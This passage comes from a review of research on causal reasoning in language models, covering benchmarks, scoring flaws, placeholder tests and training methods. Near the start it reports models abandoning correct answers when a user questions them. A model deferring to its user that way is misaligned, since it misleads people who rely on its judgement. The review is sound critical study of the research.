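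If a model abandons a correct answer so easily, it is hard to tell whether it had identified the causal relation. It may have had good grounds for its answer and deferred to the user, or it may have been guessing. We can't tell which from the answers alone, and a single-question benchmark counts both cases as successes.

Correction rates are just as hard to interpret. On the 1,360 cases, Chang and Geng asked each model "Are you sure?" about the claims it had wrongly accepted. GPT-3.5 corrected 91% of its errors and GPT-5.2 only 25%. They describe GPT-5.2 as stubborn, but every wrong answer in this set is a yes, so any changed answer counts as a correction, and a model that changed its answer whenever it was questioned would score 100%.

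GPT-5.2 corrected 78% of the same errors after a critique that identified the answer as wrong and named the causal flaw. In a later comparison on 369 errors, a critique of the same length without causal terms worked about as well for GPT-5.2 (75%, against 70% for the causal one). For GPT-4 Turbo, the causal version had a small advantage, 59% to 53%. GPT-5.2's corrections seem to have depended on a detailed prompt to reconsider rather than a reminder about confounders.

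Models can also name a flaw in a causal claim without rejecting the claim. Geng and colleagues gave five models, the newest of them Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1,000 cases with known flaws. The models named the flaw in 77% to 91% of cases, but in about half of all cases they named it and still didn't reject the claim. When told that national wealth drives both chocolate consumption and Nobel prizes, GPT-4o agreed but still concluded that the evidence "weakly supports a positive relationship". Llama 3.3 70B named the flaw and rejected the claim in only 42% of cases. Yet Chang and Geng report 96% accuracy for Llama on a dataset with the same name, so much of the shortfall probably comes from stricter marking, which fails hedged answers like GPT-4o's.

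### A reported decline on counterfactuals

Chang reports that a stronger model did worse on counterfactuals than a weaker one, and calls this a "scaling paradox". We wouldn't expect this result if stronger models grasp more causal structure. The test set, CausalT3, comes from the same project and has 454 cases, 100 of which are counterfactual claims. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 75% of the invalid counterfactual claims, while the newer GPT-5.2 rejected only 20%. GPT-5.2 answered "conditional" 92% of the time, meaning that the scenario left out something the answer depends on.

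The 55-point gap shrinks to 12 points when valid and conditional claims are also counted. In Chang's error breakdown, GPT-4 Turbo is right on 71.5% of counterfactual claims and GPT-5.2 on 59.5%, and Geng and colleagues repeat these figures. The breakdown can't describe the same 100 answers, because 71.5% of 100 is not a whole number. It probably comes from the 200 counterfactual cases that Geng and colleagues list.

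GPT-5.2 must also have hedged much less on those cases. If it had answered "conditional" 92% of the time and been right 59.5% of the time, at least 32.5% of its answers would have been wrongly conditional, but excessive hedging was 15% in the breakdown.

The answer key is inconsistent about whether hedging is an error. In one CausalT3 case, Alice presses a button and a light turns on, and the claim is that the light would not have turned on otherwise. The keyed answer is "conditional", since the light might have had another cause. In a *CausalT5k* case, Bob presses a red button and a machine beeps, and the claim has the same form, but the keyed answer is "valid". GPT-5.2 loses the mark for mentioning possible timers and other triggers. A model could get both cases right only by luck, however well it understood causation.

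Chang attributes the hedging to how GPT-5.2 expresses its answers, not to missing knowledge. In support, GPT-5.2 answered "conditional" less often when a second model, without access to the answer key, sent back answers that didn't follow from their stated reasoning. This explanation is plausible, but the checking process also changed the instructions and asked for more detailed answers, and Chang did not test these changes separately. Either way, the results show that GPT-5.2 hedges more than GPT-4 Turbo on short, vague scenarios. They are weak evidence that counterfactual reasoning declined, especially since accuracy on *METER*'s counterfactual questions, where a passage supplies the details, rose with model size.

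### Spotting an error without a hint

Asking a model whether a piece of reasoning is "valid or flawed" prompts it to look for a flaw. Du and colleagues measured how much such hints matter. They set 15 kinds of problem, each with five datasets of more than 500 records, and wrote every question in five versions with progressively fewer hints. For a case of Simpson's paradox like the hospital's, the easiest version names the confounder and asks whether the paradox is present, while the hardest asks only whether the treatment affects the outcome.

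OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, had the highest average score of the ten models, at 40.7%. It scored 60.7% on the versions with the most hints and 17.8% on those with none. The weaker models also did better with more hints. Hints also affected how much size helped. Llama 3.1 70B scored 3 points higher than the 8B version on the easiest questions, but slightly lower on the hardest. Much of larger models' advantage on tests that announce the problem may therefore not carry over to ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to look for a confounder.

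The scores are low partly because the marking is demanding. GPT-4o graded the answers against detailed rubrics, and its marks differed from those of human statisticians by an average of 11% of the maximum. The easier questions also request adjusted figures and confidence intervals, which a model may leave out when it isn't asked for them. Arithmetic was another obstacle. When o4-mini could write and run code, its score on the questions without hints rose from 17.8% to 32.8%, while its score on the easiest ones fell slightly. A model that has to work through hundreds of records without code may not notice that the results within groups differ from the overall result, and so may have no reason to suspect a confounder.

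## Calculating causal effects from a stated causal model

Some tests give a model a causal graph and its probabilities, then ask what effect an action would have or what would have happened if something had been different. In the hospital example, one such answer is the 70% recovery rate if everyone took the drug. Calculating it takes the right formula and some arithmetic, but no medical knowledge. These tests therefore measure whether a model can use the causal relations it is given to answer questions about interventions and counterfactuals, not how many true relations it knows.

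### How CLadder builds a question

Much of the research uses CLadder, a set of roughly 10,000 yes-or-no questions that Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023. A program generates each question from a structural causal model. It chooses a query at one of Pearl's three levels, calculates the answer, and names the variables to turn the model into a short story.

Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, reproduce a CLadder question about patients and a drug. Of the patients assigned to the drug, 59% take it and 29% have freckles. Of those not assigned to it, 18% take it and 30% have freckles. Does taking the drug make freckles more likely? The underlying model includes an unobserved factor, so comparing takers with non-takers could mislead. But if assignment affects freckles only by changing who takes the drug, we can divide the change in freckles by the change in drug-taking:

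(29% − 30%) / (59% − 18%) = −1/41 ≈ −0.02.

The result is negative, so the answer is no.

A model could also get this right without calculation, because drugs rarely cause freckles. CLadder therefore comes in three versions. The commonsense version uses familiar causes and effects, such as smoking and lung cancer. The anti-commonsense version pairs familiar things that have no causal link, such as smoking and ice cream sales. The nonsense version uses invented words. A model that calculates should do equally well on all three, while one that relies on prior knowledge should do best on the commonsense version. The sorting isn't perfect, though. *Caliper* includes a commonsense question in which assigning a drug cuts the share of patients with a sister from 48% to 8%.

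*From Causal Parrots to Causal Prophets?* (Shrestha, Malberg and Groh, 2025) reports that GPT-4 scored 62.03% in the original 2023 tests, where guessing would score 50%. With a prompt that set out the steps of a causal analysis, it scored 70.40%. The first LLaMA model scored 44%. These figures are long out of date, but the debate they started continues. GPT-4 might have been better at causal inference, or it might have been better at guessing answers about topics such as smoking and cancer.

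### Replacing the names with placeholders

Yu and Zhou designed *Caliper* to separate these explanations. Their program replaces the variable names in a question with placeholders, such as X1 for "smoking" and X2 for "cancer", and leaves the numbers and the correct answer unchanged. They reason that a model that works from the stated causal structure should do equally well on both versions.

They tested five small models, with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters, on 1,500 questions from the commonsense version, 500 at each level. They also tested nine large open models, with 70 billion parameters or more, on the intervention questions. The table shows average accuracy (%).

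| Models and questions | Original names | Placeholders | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, association | 50.8 | 51.2 | −0.4 |
| Small, intervention | 61.8 | 54.2 | 7.6 |
| Small, counterfactual | 56.0 | 53.4 | 2.7 |
| Large, intervention | 64.2 | 57.5 | 6.7 |

On intervention questions, 13 of the 14 models did worse with placeholders. Among the small models, the drop was largest in stories where most people already have a view about the effect. Accuracy fell by an average of 21.3 points in stories about vaccines and 12.1 in those about smoking, but rose by 8.8 points in those about water. When Yu and Zhou started from the nonsense version instead, placeholders made no difference on average. They conclude that the models show little evidence of structural causal reasoning without familiar names, and that scaling from 14 billion to 671 billion parameters doesn't close the gap.

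The main problem with this conclusion is that the models had to answer immediately. The prompt asked for yes or no as the first word, and Yu and Zhou scored the probabilities each model gave to those two words. Few people could do the freckles calculation without writing anything down, and many would guess based on their intuitions about freckles. The test shows that models do the same when they have to answer immediately, but it doesn't show what they can calculate when they can write out the steps.

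Two results that Yu and Zhou offer as controls are also uninformative. They argue that if placeholders only made questions harder to read, accuracy would have fallen on association questions too. But the small models were already guessing on those, at 50.8%, so their accuracy had almost no room to fall. The nonsense version has the same problem. On its intervention questions, Qwen2.5-7B always answered no, Mistral-7B answered yes 92% of the time, and the other three models scored near chance.

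The placeholders can also remove information needed to answer a question. Yu and Zhou print three examples, chosen because one model, Qwen2.5-14B, lost the most confidence on them. In one, an alarm rings for 42% of people who do not drink coffee and 66% of people who do, and the original question is whether drinking coffee makes the alarm more likely to ring. The program replaced "drinking" but not "drink", so the anonymised version gives facts about people who "drink coffee", followed by the question "Will X2 coffee increase the chance of ringing X1?" The model went from a certain yes to an unsure no, which seems a fair response to that sentence. In the freckles example, the facts give the probability of X3, but the question is about X2, a placeholder for "treatment". This may be a misprint, since the replacement rule should have produced X3. In the third example, only the grammar is damaged.

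Three hand-picked cases can't show how common the fault is. Yu and Zhou acknowledge that some phrases become mildly ungrammatical, but argue that this can't be the main cause because the drop appears only at some levels and in some stories. The difference between stories is reasonable support for their argument, but the difference between levels isn't, because the association scores were so close to guessing. None of the three printed questions describes the causal graph. If the models saw only that text, the names were their main clue to which variable affects which, so even a good reasoner would do worse without them.

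### Removing every noun

Yu and Zhou report much larger drops on two other tests, CRASS and e-CARE. CRASS has 274 multiple-choice questions about what would have happened in an altered situation, and e-CARE covers everyday causes and effects. The large models lost 29.6 points on CRASS and 18.0 on e-CARE, more than the small models did.

Neither test supplies a causal model, so the program replaced every noun with a placeholder. Suppose a question says that a man dropped a glass on concrete and asks what would have happened if he had dropped it on a pillow. With placeholders, it says that an X1 dropped an X2 on X3 and asks what would have happened if the X1 had dropped it on an X4. Nobody could answer that, however well they understood causation, because the answer depends on knowing about glass and pillows. In e-CARE, the share of correct answers that turned wrong rose from 20.9% when the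 program replaced at most two nouns to 36.9% when it replaced eight or more. We would expect this if each noun carried some of the needed information.

Large models' scores also had more room to fall, because they averaged 91.6% on the original CRASS questions, compared with 74.8% for the small models. Their scores dropped more with placeholders but were still higher, at 62.0% against 47.8%.

The same problem affects the comparison of model sizes on CLadder. To find out whether stronger models calculate better, we should follow accuracy on the anonymised questions, not the size of the drop. The averages for small and large models mix several developers, but Yu and Zhou tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 on the intervention questions:

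| Qwen2.5 model | Original names | Placeholders | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 61.8 | 52.0 | 9.8 |
| 14 billion | 64.0 | 55.4 | 8.6 |
| 72 billion | 68.2 | 63.0 | 5.2 |

Here accuracy with placeholders rises by 11 points from the smallest model to the largest, and the drop nearly halves. Llama's accuracy with placeholders also rose, from 53.6% at 8 billion parameters to 60.8% at 70 billion, but its drop grew. Among the three DeepSeek models, accuracy with placeholders fell from 54.8% for V3 to 50.8% for the later V3.2. Their scores with the original names fell too, which suggests that snap answers are a poor guide to a model's strength.

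### Models that can write out their reasoning

Shrestha and colleagues tested 13 models on CLadder and asked for a yes or no at the end of the response, so that models could work through the problem first. They had GPT-4o write new variants of 1,000 commonsense questions and checked the variants by hand. The anti-commonsense variant replaces the effect with an unrelated noun, and the nonsense variant replaces both cause and effect with random four-letter words. The table shows accuracy (%) for eight of the models.

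| Model | Commonsense | Anti-commonsense | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 55.3 | 52.9 | 51.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79.7 | 79.0 | 77.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58.2 | 56.5 | 57.7 |
| GPT-4o | 84.3 | 82.4 | 79.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 80.1 |
| o3-mini | 86.3 | 86.9 | 87.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 89.1 | 88.2 | 86.9 |

The comparison between the two Llama models is the most useful because they come from the same family. The larger model scored 15 points higher on commonsense questions and 23 points higher on nonsense questions, which use invented words. The gap widened because the smaller model's score fell 11 points without familiar names, while the larger model's fell less than 3. This suggests that the larger model's advantage was not limited to better guesses about familiar things. The scores of the two reasoning models at the bottom of the table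 barely depended on names.

On Yu and Zhou's intervention questions, DeepSeek V3 had to answer immediately and scored 65.0% with familiar names and 54.8% with placeholders. On Shrestha and colleagues' test, it could write before answering and scored 87.3% on the commonsense version and 86.3% on the nonsense version. Part of the improvement is explained by a difference in the questions. Shrestha and colleagues left out questions about which variables to adjust for, which make up half of Yu and Zhou's intervention set and which small models answered at close to chance. But this omission doesn't easily explain why the drop between the familiar and unfamiliar versions nearly disappeared.

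Some of Yu and Zhou's own results agree with this. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model they analysed separately, dropped 3.2 points on CLadder, about half the average drop for the other large models, although about a fifth of its outputs contained no usable answer. When they showed Qwen2.5-14B five solved examples with ordinary names, it scored 72.2% on anonymised intervention questions, compared with 64.0% on the original questions without examples. When they had small models reason in steps, the models gave no usable answer in 15% to 70% of cases. But they limited those responses to 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words, which probably cut many of them off.

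Shrestha and colleagues also read 100 wrong answers from GPT-4o and 100 from the smaller GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini relied on intuition instead of calculating in 40 cases, and GPT-4o did so in 23. GPT-4o more often tried to calculate but used the wrong formula, which accounted for 27 of its errors and 14 of GPT-4o mini's.

Counterfactual questions remained the hardest. Across the 13 models, accuracy on the commonsense version averaged 84.4% for association, 83.8% for interventions and 66.8% for counterfactuals. When Shrestha and colleagues had GPT-4o write and run a program using DoWhy, a library for causal inference, and answer from the result, its accuracy on commonsense counterfactuals rose from 70.1% to 92.5%. The prompt included a worked program for each of the three levels, so GPT-4o had some guidance on method as well as help with the arithmetic.

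### Teaching small models the method

A small model can also learn to do these calculations. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Causal Reasoning*, trained four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to write out a causal graph before reasoning about it. They gave DeepSeek R1 questions from CLadder, along with the correct graphs, and had it write solutions that referred to the graph at each step. They kept 6,357 solutions that reached the right answer, then made extra copies with the variables and arrows listed in a different order.

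The trained Llama 3.1 8B scored 95.33% on test questions about other stories, while the best result Li and colleagues got by prompting the same model was 72.88%. Its accuracy on counterfactuals rose from 65.31% to 93.06%. They describe the overall score as the first above human performance, which they put at 94.8%. That figure comes from an earlier survey, and the difference is about ten of the 1,906 test questions, so it is safer to say the model matched people.

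This small model outscored its teacher, DeepSeek R1, which is far stronger in general and scored 89.1% in the test by Shrestha and colleagues. The samples differ, but practice on one kind of question can clearly make up for much weaker general capability. The skill may also be narrow, because the training and test questions came from the same generator, with the same question types and a small set of graph shapes. On WIQA, a test about the effects of changes to processes described in a paragraph, training raised Llama's score only from 52.36% to 55.66%, or about seven questions out of 212. Little of the 22-point gain on CLadder carried over, though this doesn't show that the training failed, since WIQA requires knowledge and reading more than formulas.

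### Reinforcement learning and model size

CLadder requires a model to interpret a story as well as calculate. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) removed the story. They generated random graphs of ten yes-or-no variables and gave the model each full graph with all its probabilities. The model had to return the probability of each value of one variable, correct to about one percentage point, so a hunch or a rough estimate would not be enough.

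They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters in two ways. Under reinforcement learning, the model wrote out its reasoning and earned a reward mainly for a correct final answer. Under supervised fine-tuning, it learned to produce the correct answer directly.

Reinforcement learning worked better on association and intervention questions for the two larger models, but worse at every level for the smallest, which had 3 billion parameters. Before training, the smallest model's step-by-step calculations nearly always failed, so reinforcement learning had almost nothing to reward. After training, the model stated an answer without calculating. The larger models succeeded often enough to improve. They also generalized better to levels they had not trained on than the models trained to answer directly.

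Reinforcement learning changed how the larger models reasoned. To find the probability of one variable, a model has to add up the probabilities of every combination of the other relevant variables. It can do this in one large sum or eliminate one or two variables at a time, which leaves fewer chances for error. After training, the larger models more often eliminated variables in steps. Lu and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, check the written reasoning for mistakes such as dropping a dependency or treating an intervention as an observation. Larger models made fewer of these mistakes, and training reduced them further. In a small sample of 30 cases, o4-mini agreed with one of the researchers in 25 about whether the reasoning contained an error.

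Part of the advantage of reinforcement learning comes from writing out the steps. On association and intervention questions, the 32-billion-parameter model did better when prompted to reason, without further training, than after fine-tuning to answer directly. Before either kind of training, larger models were more accurate both when they reasoned first and when they answered directly, but size helped more when they reasoned. A test that requires immediate answers, as *Caliper* does, will therefore understate how much size helps.

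In this experiment, association questions were harder than intervention questions, the reverse of Pearl's ordering. Pearl ranks the levels by how much one has to know to answer the questions, but here the prompt supplies all the necessary information. In the hospital example, predicting recovery if everyone takes the drug requires adding two products. Finding the probability that a patient who recovered was a severe case requires reasoning backwards from outcome to severity. Severe patients who recover make up 23% of all patients and mild patients who recover make up 37%, each figure being a sum over takers and non-takers, so the probability is 23 / (23 + 37), or 38%. A model that does better on interventions than on associations therefore does not necessarily have a special grasp of causation.

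Every model did poorly on counterfactual questions, and reinforcement learning gave worse results on them than direct fine-tuning at all three model sizes. In the reasoning that Lu and colleagues read, no model, before or after training, took the first step of Pearl's procedure, which is to use the facts of the case to update the background variables. Describing a suitable method in the prompt made little difference. Much stronger models may do better, but in this family, scaling from 3 to 32 billion parameters did not produce a model that learned to use the procedure.

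### Simulators with meaningless names

Researchers can also generate unlimited practice problems, because a computer can calculate the answers. In *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026), GPT-5 wrote structural causal models as short computer programs, adding one variable at a time until there were ten. The variables had meaningless four-letter names. Running a program gives the answer to any question about an intervention or a counterfactual. Astorga and colleagues write that earlier tests instead depend on fixed sets of problems that people have curated. These include tests of whether models can combine several causal effects, and CausalARC, which uses abstract puzzles unlike a model's training data.

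Qwen2.5-3B was trained on its own correct solutions, starting with programs of two variables and working up to eight. It was then tested on new programs, some with meaningless names and some about medicine. A model got credit only if it predicted the value of every variable correctly, which partly explains the low percentage scores in the table.

| Model | Meaningless names | Medical names |
|---|---|---|
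| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 14.73 | 18.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 22.48 | 28.90 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 25.83 | 39.59 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained | 39.18 | 31.07 |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.73 | 60.88 |

After training, the 3-billion-parameter model came within six points of GPT-5.5 on programs with meaningless names. It also improved on medical programs, which this training did not include, but remained 30 points behind GPT-5.5 on them. Some of the skill it gained was therefore general, but much of it was specific to the kind of program used in training.

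All four untrained models did better on the medical programs, and the advantage grew with overall score, from 3.5 points for the weakest model to 16 for GPT-5.5. This looks like the reliance on familiar names that Yu and Zhou describe, here in a much stronger model. But GPT-5 wrote the two sets separately, so the medical programs may have been simpler. Separating the two explanations would require running the same medical programs with only the names changed.

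Training can also work without a stronger teacher model. When Astorga and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on programs it had written itself, it improved about as much as when they trained it on programs written by GPT-5. The correct answers came from running the code, so the model didn't need to supply them.

### People and models on the same collider

Most people could not answer a CLadder question without pen and paper. Dettki, Lake and colleagues used a simpler task, which people can do by judgement, in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* They took the answers 48 students gave in a 2017 experiment and gave four models the same problems. In one problem, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility, which makes mobility a collider. The students and models were given some facts about a society and rated how likely another fact was, from 0 to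 100. The models had to reply with only a number.

If we know nothing about mobility, learning that urbanisation is high should not change our estimate of interest in religion, because the two causes are independent. The students wrongly rated one cause as more likely when the other was present, and GPT-3.5 made the same mistake to a greater degree. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus gave about the same rating either way.

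The other pattern is "explaining away". If we know mobility is high, learning that urbanisation is also high should make low interest in religion less likely, since urbanisation already accounts for the mobility. Gemini's ratings fell clearly, while the students' and GPT-4o's fell only a little. Claude's and GPT-3.5's ratings rose. No model got every part of this pattern right.

Dettki and colleagues then fitted a causal model to each set of answers. The last column of the table shows the correlation between the actual answers and the fitted model's predictions.

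| | Correlation with students' answers | Correlation with best-fitting causal model |
|---|---|---|
| Students | – | 0.77 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.88 |

GPT-4o's answers were more consistent than the students', a large improvement on GPT-3.5, whose answers were less consistent than theirs. Neither model wrote out any reasoning, so models can give sensible immediate answers about causes when the problem needs no arithmetic. The comparison with people is less certain, because the students answered with a slider that started at 50, which may have pulled their ratings towards the middle. The problems also gave no probabilities, so the researchers chose the strength of each cause afterwards to fit the answers. A high correlation therefore shows that the answers are consistent with one another, but many different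 sets of answers could be.

### When nobody states the causal model

Outside tests, people rarely provide a causal graph with their questions. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) collects 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if the US had let women fly combat missions in the Second World War. To answer them, a model has to identify which variables matter and how they affect one another.

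Such a question has no single right answer, so GPT-5.4 scored each response in two ways. It broke the response into causal steps and checked whether the text clearly supported each one. It also checked the response against a list of requirements written for that question, such as explaining how the air force would have recruited and trained the women. The final score is the average of the two scores.

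GPT-5.5 scored highest of six leading models, at 64.62, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.11. The lowest of the six scored 51.99, and four smaller models, with 4 to 20 billion parameters, scored between 40.80 and 44.36. Apart from one swap between neighbours, the six ranked in the same order as on a general index of model strength from the testing company Artificial Analysis (rank correlation 0.94). On CounterBench, a test of counterfactuals where the causal structure is stated, the correlation with the index was 0.37. The six models scored higher and closer together there, so small differences could easily reorder them.

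Longer answers did not score noticeably higher, and a Claude model used as a second grader ranked the six models in the same order. Stronger models also seemed better at staying within the imagined situation. Among responses that scored below 60, 14.5% of GPT-5.5's strayed from it, compared with 30% to 39% for the other five models.

The results are consistent with stronger models reasoning better about counterfactuals, but also with a general improvement in writing explanations. The check on causal steps measures whether the response makes the link between two statements clear, regardless of whether the link is true. A model that wrote, clearly but wrongly, that women pilots would have caused a shortage of aircraft fuel could get full credit for that step. The list of requirements catches some such errors, but Wang and colleagues note that neither score is a judgement of what would really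 have happened.

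## Finding unfamiliar causal relations from data and experiments

The calculation tests state the causal model in the prompt. Harder tests hide it, and the language model must infer the causal graph from measurements or from its own experiments. A program generates each hidden system at random, so the system can't have appeared in any model's training data. The researchers know every arrow in the graph, so they can calculate recall and precision exactly. Of all the tests, these come closest to measuring, without contamination, the share of causal relations a model captures. But they measure how well a model finds new relations, and a model that does this poorly could still have learned most of what textbooks say about heart disease.

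Most of these tests follow the same plan. A program generates a causal graph and adds equations to make a structural causal model. An agent, a language model that can take actions and see their results, receives some records from the system and can run a limited number of experiments. It then submits a causal graph, an answer to a practical question, or both.

### What records alone can't settle

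Suppose we have records of radiation, temperature and conductivity for some crystals. All three vary together, but among crystals with the same temperature, radiation and conductivity are unrelated. Radiation might affect temperature, which then affects conductivity. The chain might also run the other way, or temperature might affect both of the others. All three causal graphs predict the same pattern, so we can't distinguish them by collecting more records. Statisticians call such graphs Markov equivalent. If radiation and conductivity both affected temperature instead, making temperature a collider, they would be unrelated overall, and we could detect that difference in the records.

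An experiment can distinguish between Markov equivalent graphs. If the agent changes the radiation and both other properties change too, only the chain that starts with radiation fits the result. An agent without experiments should leave some arrows undecided, however capable it is.

### An episode in an artificial laboratory

*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets this task in a fictional laboratory. The agent reads records of earlier crystals and can use a machine to adjust one test crystal. It must then predict the resonance frequency of another crystal, in a reactor, whose other properties it can see. Every crystal obeys the same hidden equations. At each step the agent writes down its current causal graph and its equation for frequency, so the researchers can score its hypothesis as well as its prediction. When there are four variables, the agent starts with two records and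 can run up to 12 experiments.

The numbers below are invented, but the rules are the laboratory's. Each experiment adds 10 to one property's base level, and earlier changes stay in place.

| Experiment | Radiation | Temperature | Conductivity | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 10 | 25 | 30 | 155 |
| Raise radiation | 20 | 45 | 40 | 225 |
| Raise temperature | 20 | 55 | 40 | 255 |
| Raise conductivity | 20 | 55 | 50 | 265 |

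Raising temperature by 10 changes only frequency, by 30, so frequency rises by 3 for each unit of temperature. By the same reasoning, it rises by 1 for each unit of conductivity. Raising radiation moved everything. Temperature rose by 20 and conductivity by 10, which should add 60 + 10 = 70 to the frequency. That is exactly the observed rise, so radiation has no direct effect on frequency. The graph therefore has four arrows, from radiation to temperature and conductivity, and from each of those to frequency. The equation is

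frequency = 50 + 3 × temperature + conductivity.

If the reactor crystal has a temperature of 30 and a conductivity of 12, the agent should answer 152.

Yang and colleagues ran 50 episodes per model at each size from three to seven variables. For two of these sizes, the table gives the percentage of correct predictions and the recall and precision of the graphs.

| Model | Correct, 4 variables | Recall | Precision | Correct, 7 variables | Recall | Precision |
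|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, no long reasoning | 52% | 0.49 | 0.65 | 22% | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3.5, long reasoning | 52% | 0.56 | 0.71 | 36% | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5-mini | 48% | 0.78 | 0.83 | 16% | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.2, high effort | 94% | 0.97 | 0.96 | 64% | 0.70 | 0.86 |

GPT-5.2 had higher recall and precision than GPT-5-mini at all five sizes. Neither response bias nor memory easily explains this result. It is some of the best evidence that stronger models identify more causal relations, although it comes from only two models by one developer. Part of the gain may come from the high-effort setting, which gives GPT-5.2 more computation for its written reasoning.

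Ranking models by their predictions can give a different order from ranking them by recall, the share of the causal graph's arrows they find. With seven variables, Qwen3.5 with long reasoning predicted the frequency correctly more than twice as often as GPT-5-mini but found fewer of the arrows.

### Right predictions from half a graph

GPT-5.2's predictions were much better than its graphs when it had records but no experiments. With six variables and 20 records, it predicted 92% of frequencies correctly, but its graphs had a recall of only 0.32. With five records and 20 experiments, recall was 0.78 and accuracy was 80%. Yang and colleagues conclude that predicting well is different from understanding causes.

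The details suggest a less worrying explanation. In the runs without experiments, GPT-5.2 found every arrow into frequency and asserted no false arrows. It left out the arrows among the other properties, whose directions are often impossible to establish from records. The reactor question never requires those arrows. In the invented example, an agent that lists only the arrows from temperature and conductivity to frequency has a recall of 0.5 and still answers 152.

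The missing arrows would matter if the agent had to predict the effect of an action. Suppose someone raises the original test crystal's radiation by 10. An agent with only the frequency equation has no reason to expect temperature or conductivity to change, so it will predict that the frequency stays at 155, when it would actually rise to 225. Unlike the reactor question, a question like this about a new crystal would test whether the agent uses its graph to answer questions about interventions.

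Song and Cai (2027), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, prove a related result for systems with a hidden common cause. Even the best possible predictor trained on observations can mispredict what happens when an agent acts, and more observations won't remove the error. In the hospital with no record of severity, the error is 12 percentage points, because the recovery rate is 58% in the records but would be 70% if everyone took the drug.

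Some of the graph scores in the crystal laboratory may also understate how much of the graph a model identified. With four variables and the ability to run experiments, but no initial records, GPT-5.2 predicted every frequency correctly in two of the three settings. Yet its F1 for the arrows into frequency was only about 0.33. It could hardly have calculated all those frequencies without identifying which properties determine them, so its written hypotheses were probably incomplete.

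### Stopping before checking

GPT-5-mini often stopped too soon. In both successful and failed episodes, it left about half of its experiments unused. In failed episodes, its final hypothesis often contradicted data it had already collected. When Yang and colleagues made it check its final hypothesis against those data before answering, its accuracy with four variables rose from 48% to 60%. That is six more episodes out of 50, so chance may explain part of the gain. Allowing more experiments brought only modest gains, as one would expect if the model wasn't using all the experiments it already had.

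GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 90% when it received the results of well-chosen experiments instead of choosing its own, but the F1 of its graph fell from 0.79 to 0.73. The extra data helped it fit the frequency equation but not find the rest of the graph.

The agent's causal knowledge was fragile in other ways too. When the researchers kept the same graphs but made the equations quadratic, accuracy halved to 24%, while recall fell only from 0.78 to 0.67. The agent could still find most of the arrows, but it often got the sizes of the effects wrong. If we measure only the share of relations found, an arrow counts as fully correct even when the model has badly misjudged its strength.

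### Language models against a classical algorithm

The equations in the crystal laboratory usually have no random noise, so a single experiment can reveal an exact coefficient. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) uses noisy systems of four to seven variables without meaningful names, and the agent sees only 15 to 50 records. An experiment sets one variable to a chosen value and returns 10 to 25 new samples.

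The researchers compared two language models with the PC algorithm, a standard statistical method. PC starts by linking every pair of variables, then removes a link if the two are unrelated, or become unrelated once other variables are held fixed. It then uses colliders to find the direction of some of the remaining links. To find the other directions, the researchers added a simple rule of experimenting on the variable with the most links of unknown direction and seeing which of its neighbours change.

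The comparison also included graphs drawn at random without using the data. Every method was tested on the same 48 systems. The first three columns are percentages.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Structural Hamming distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC with experiments | 66.9 | 32.8 | 42.7 | 4.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.0 | 29.6 | 31.7 | 7.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.3 | 19.3 | 22.9 | 9.27 |
| Random graphs | 35.0 | 25.0 | 23.6 | 8.18 |

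GPT-5.4 found fewer true arrows than random drawing did. Sonnet found slightly more than random drawing, but its precision was no better. Both models had a worse structural Hamming distance than an empty graph, which would average 6.8 because the true graphs have 6.8 arrows on average.

Deb and colleagues warn that their graphs are too dense for these scores to be very informative. In a typical system, six of the ten pairs of variables are linked by an arrow. An arrow drawn at random between two variables has a 60% chance of joining a linked pair and a 50% chance of pointing the right way, so it is correct 30% of the time. Sparser graphs lower the F1 score of random guessing from 23.6% to 16.9%, and the researchers plan to use them in the next version of the benchmark. They present the current results as an audit of the benchmark rather than a judgment of the models.

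The PC algorithm found more of the correct arrows when given experiments, but the language models showed no sign of doing so. PC's recall rose from 10.0% with records alone to 32.8% with experiments, while GPT-5.4's barely changed, from 19.2% to 19.3%, and Sonnet's fell from 34.5% to 29.6%. Sonnet's fall may be chance, since there were only eight systems at each of six levels of difficulty.

The comparison disadvantaged the models because they couldn't run code, whereas a model with a programming tool could run PC itself. They had to infer relations directly from columns of noisy numbers or call ready-made statistical tests one at a time. Access to those tests made both models more cautious and lowered their F1. Sonnet still beat PC on the two levels with the fewest records, with an F1 of 31.9% against 15.2% on the harder of them. The benchmark covers only two language models, from different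 developers, so it can't show how performance changes with capability.

### Is there a limit on what training can achieve?

Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, argue that such failures are unavoidable for models that judge whole graphs. If they are right, greater capability won't help. Their tests list in words which variables correlate and which are independent given others. The model has to decide whether a causal claim is true in every graph that fits the list.

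Their proof concerns two answers that look almost the same to the model. Let δ measure how different they look, with 0 meaning identical. For the type of predictor they study, the difference between the scores of the two answers is at most

Bκ√(2δ),

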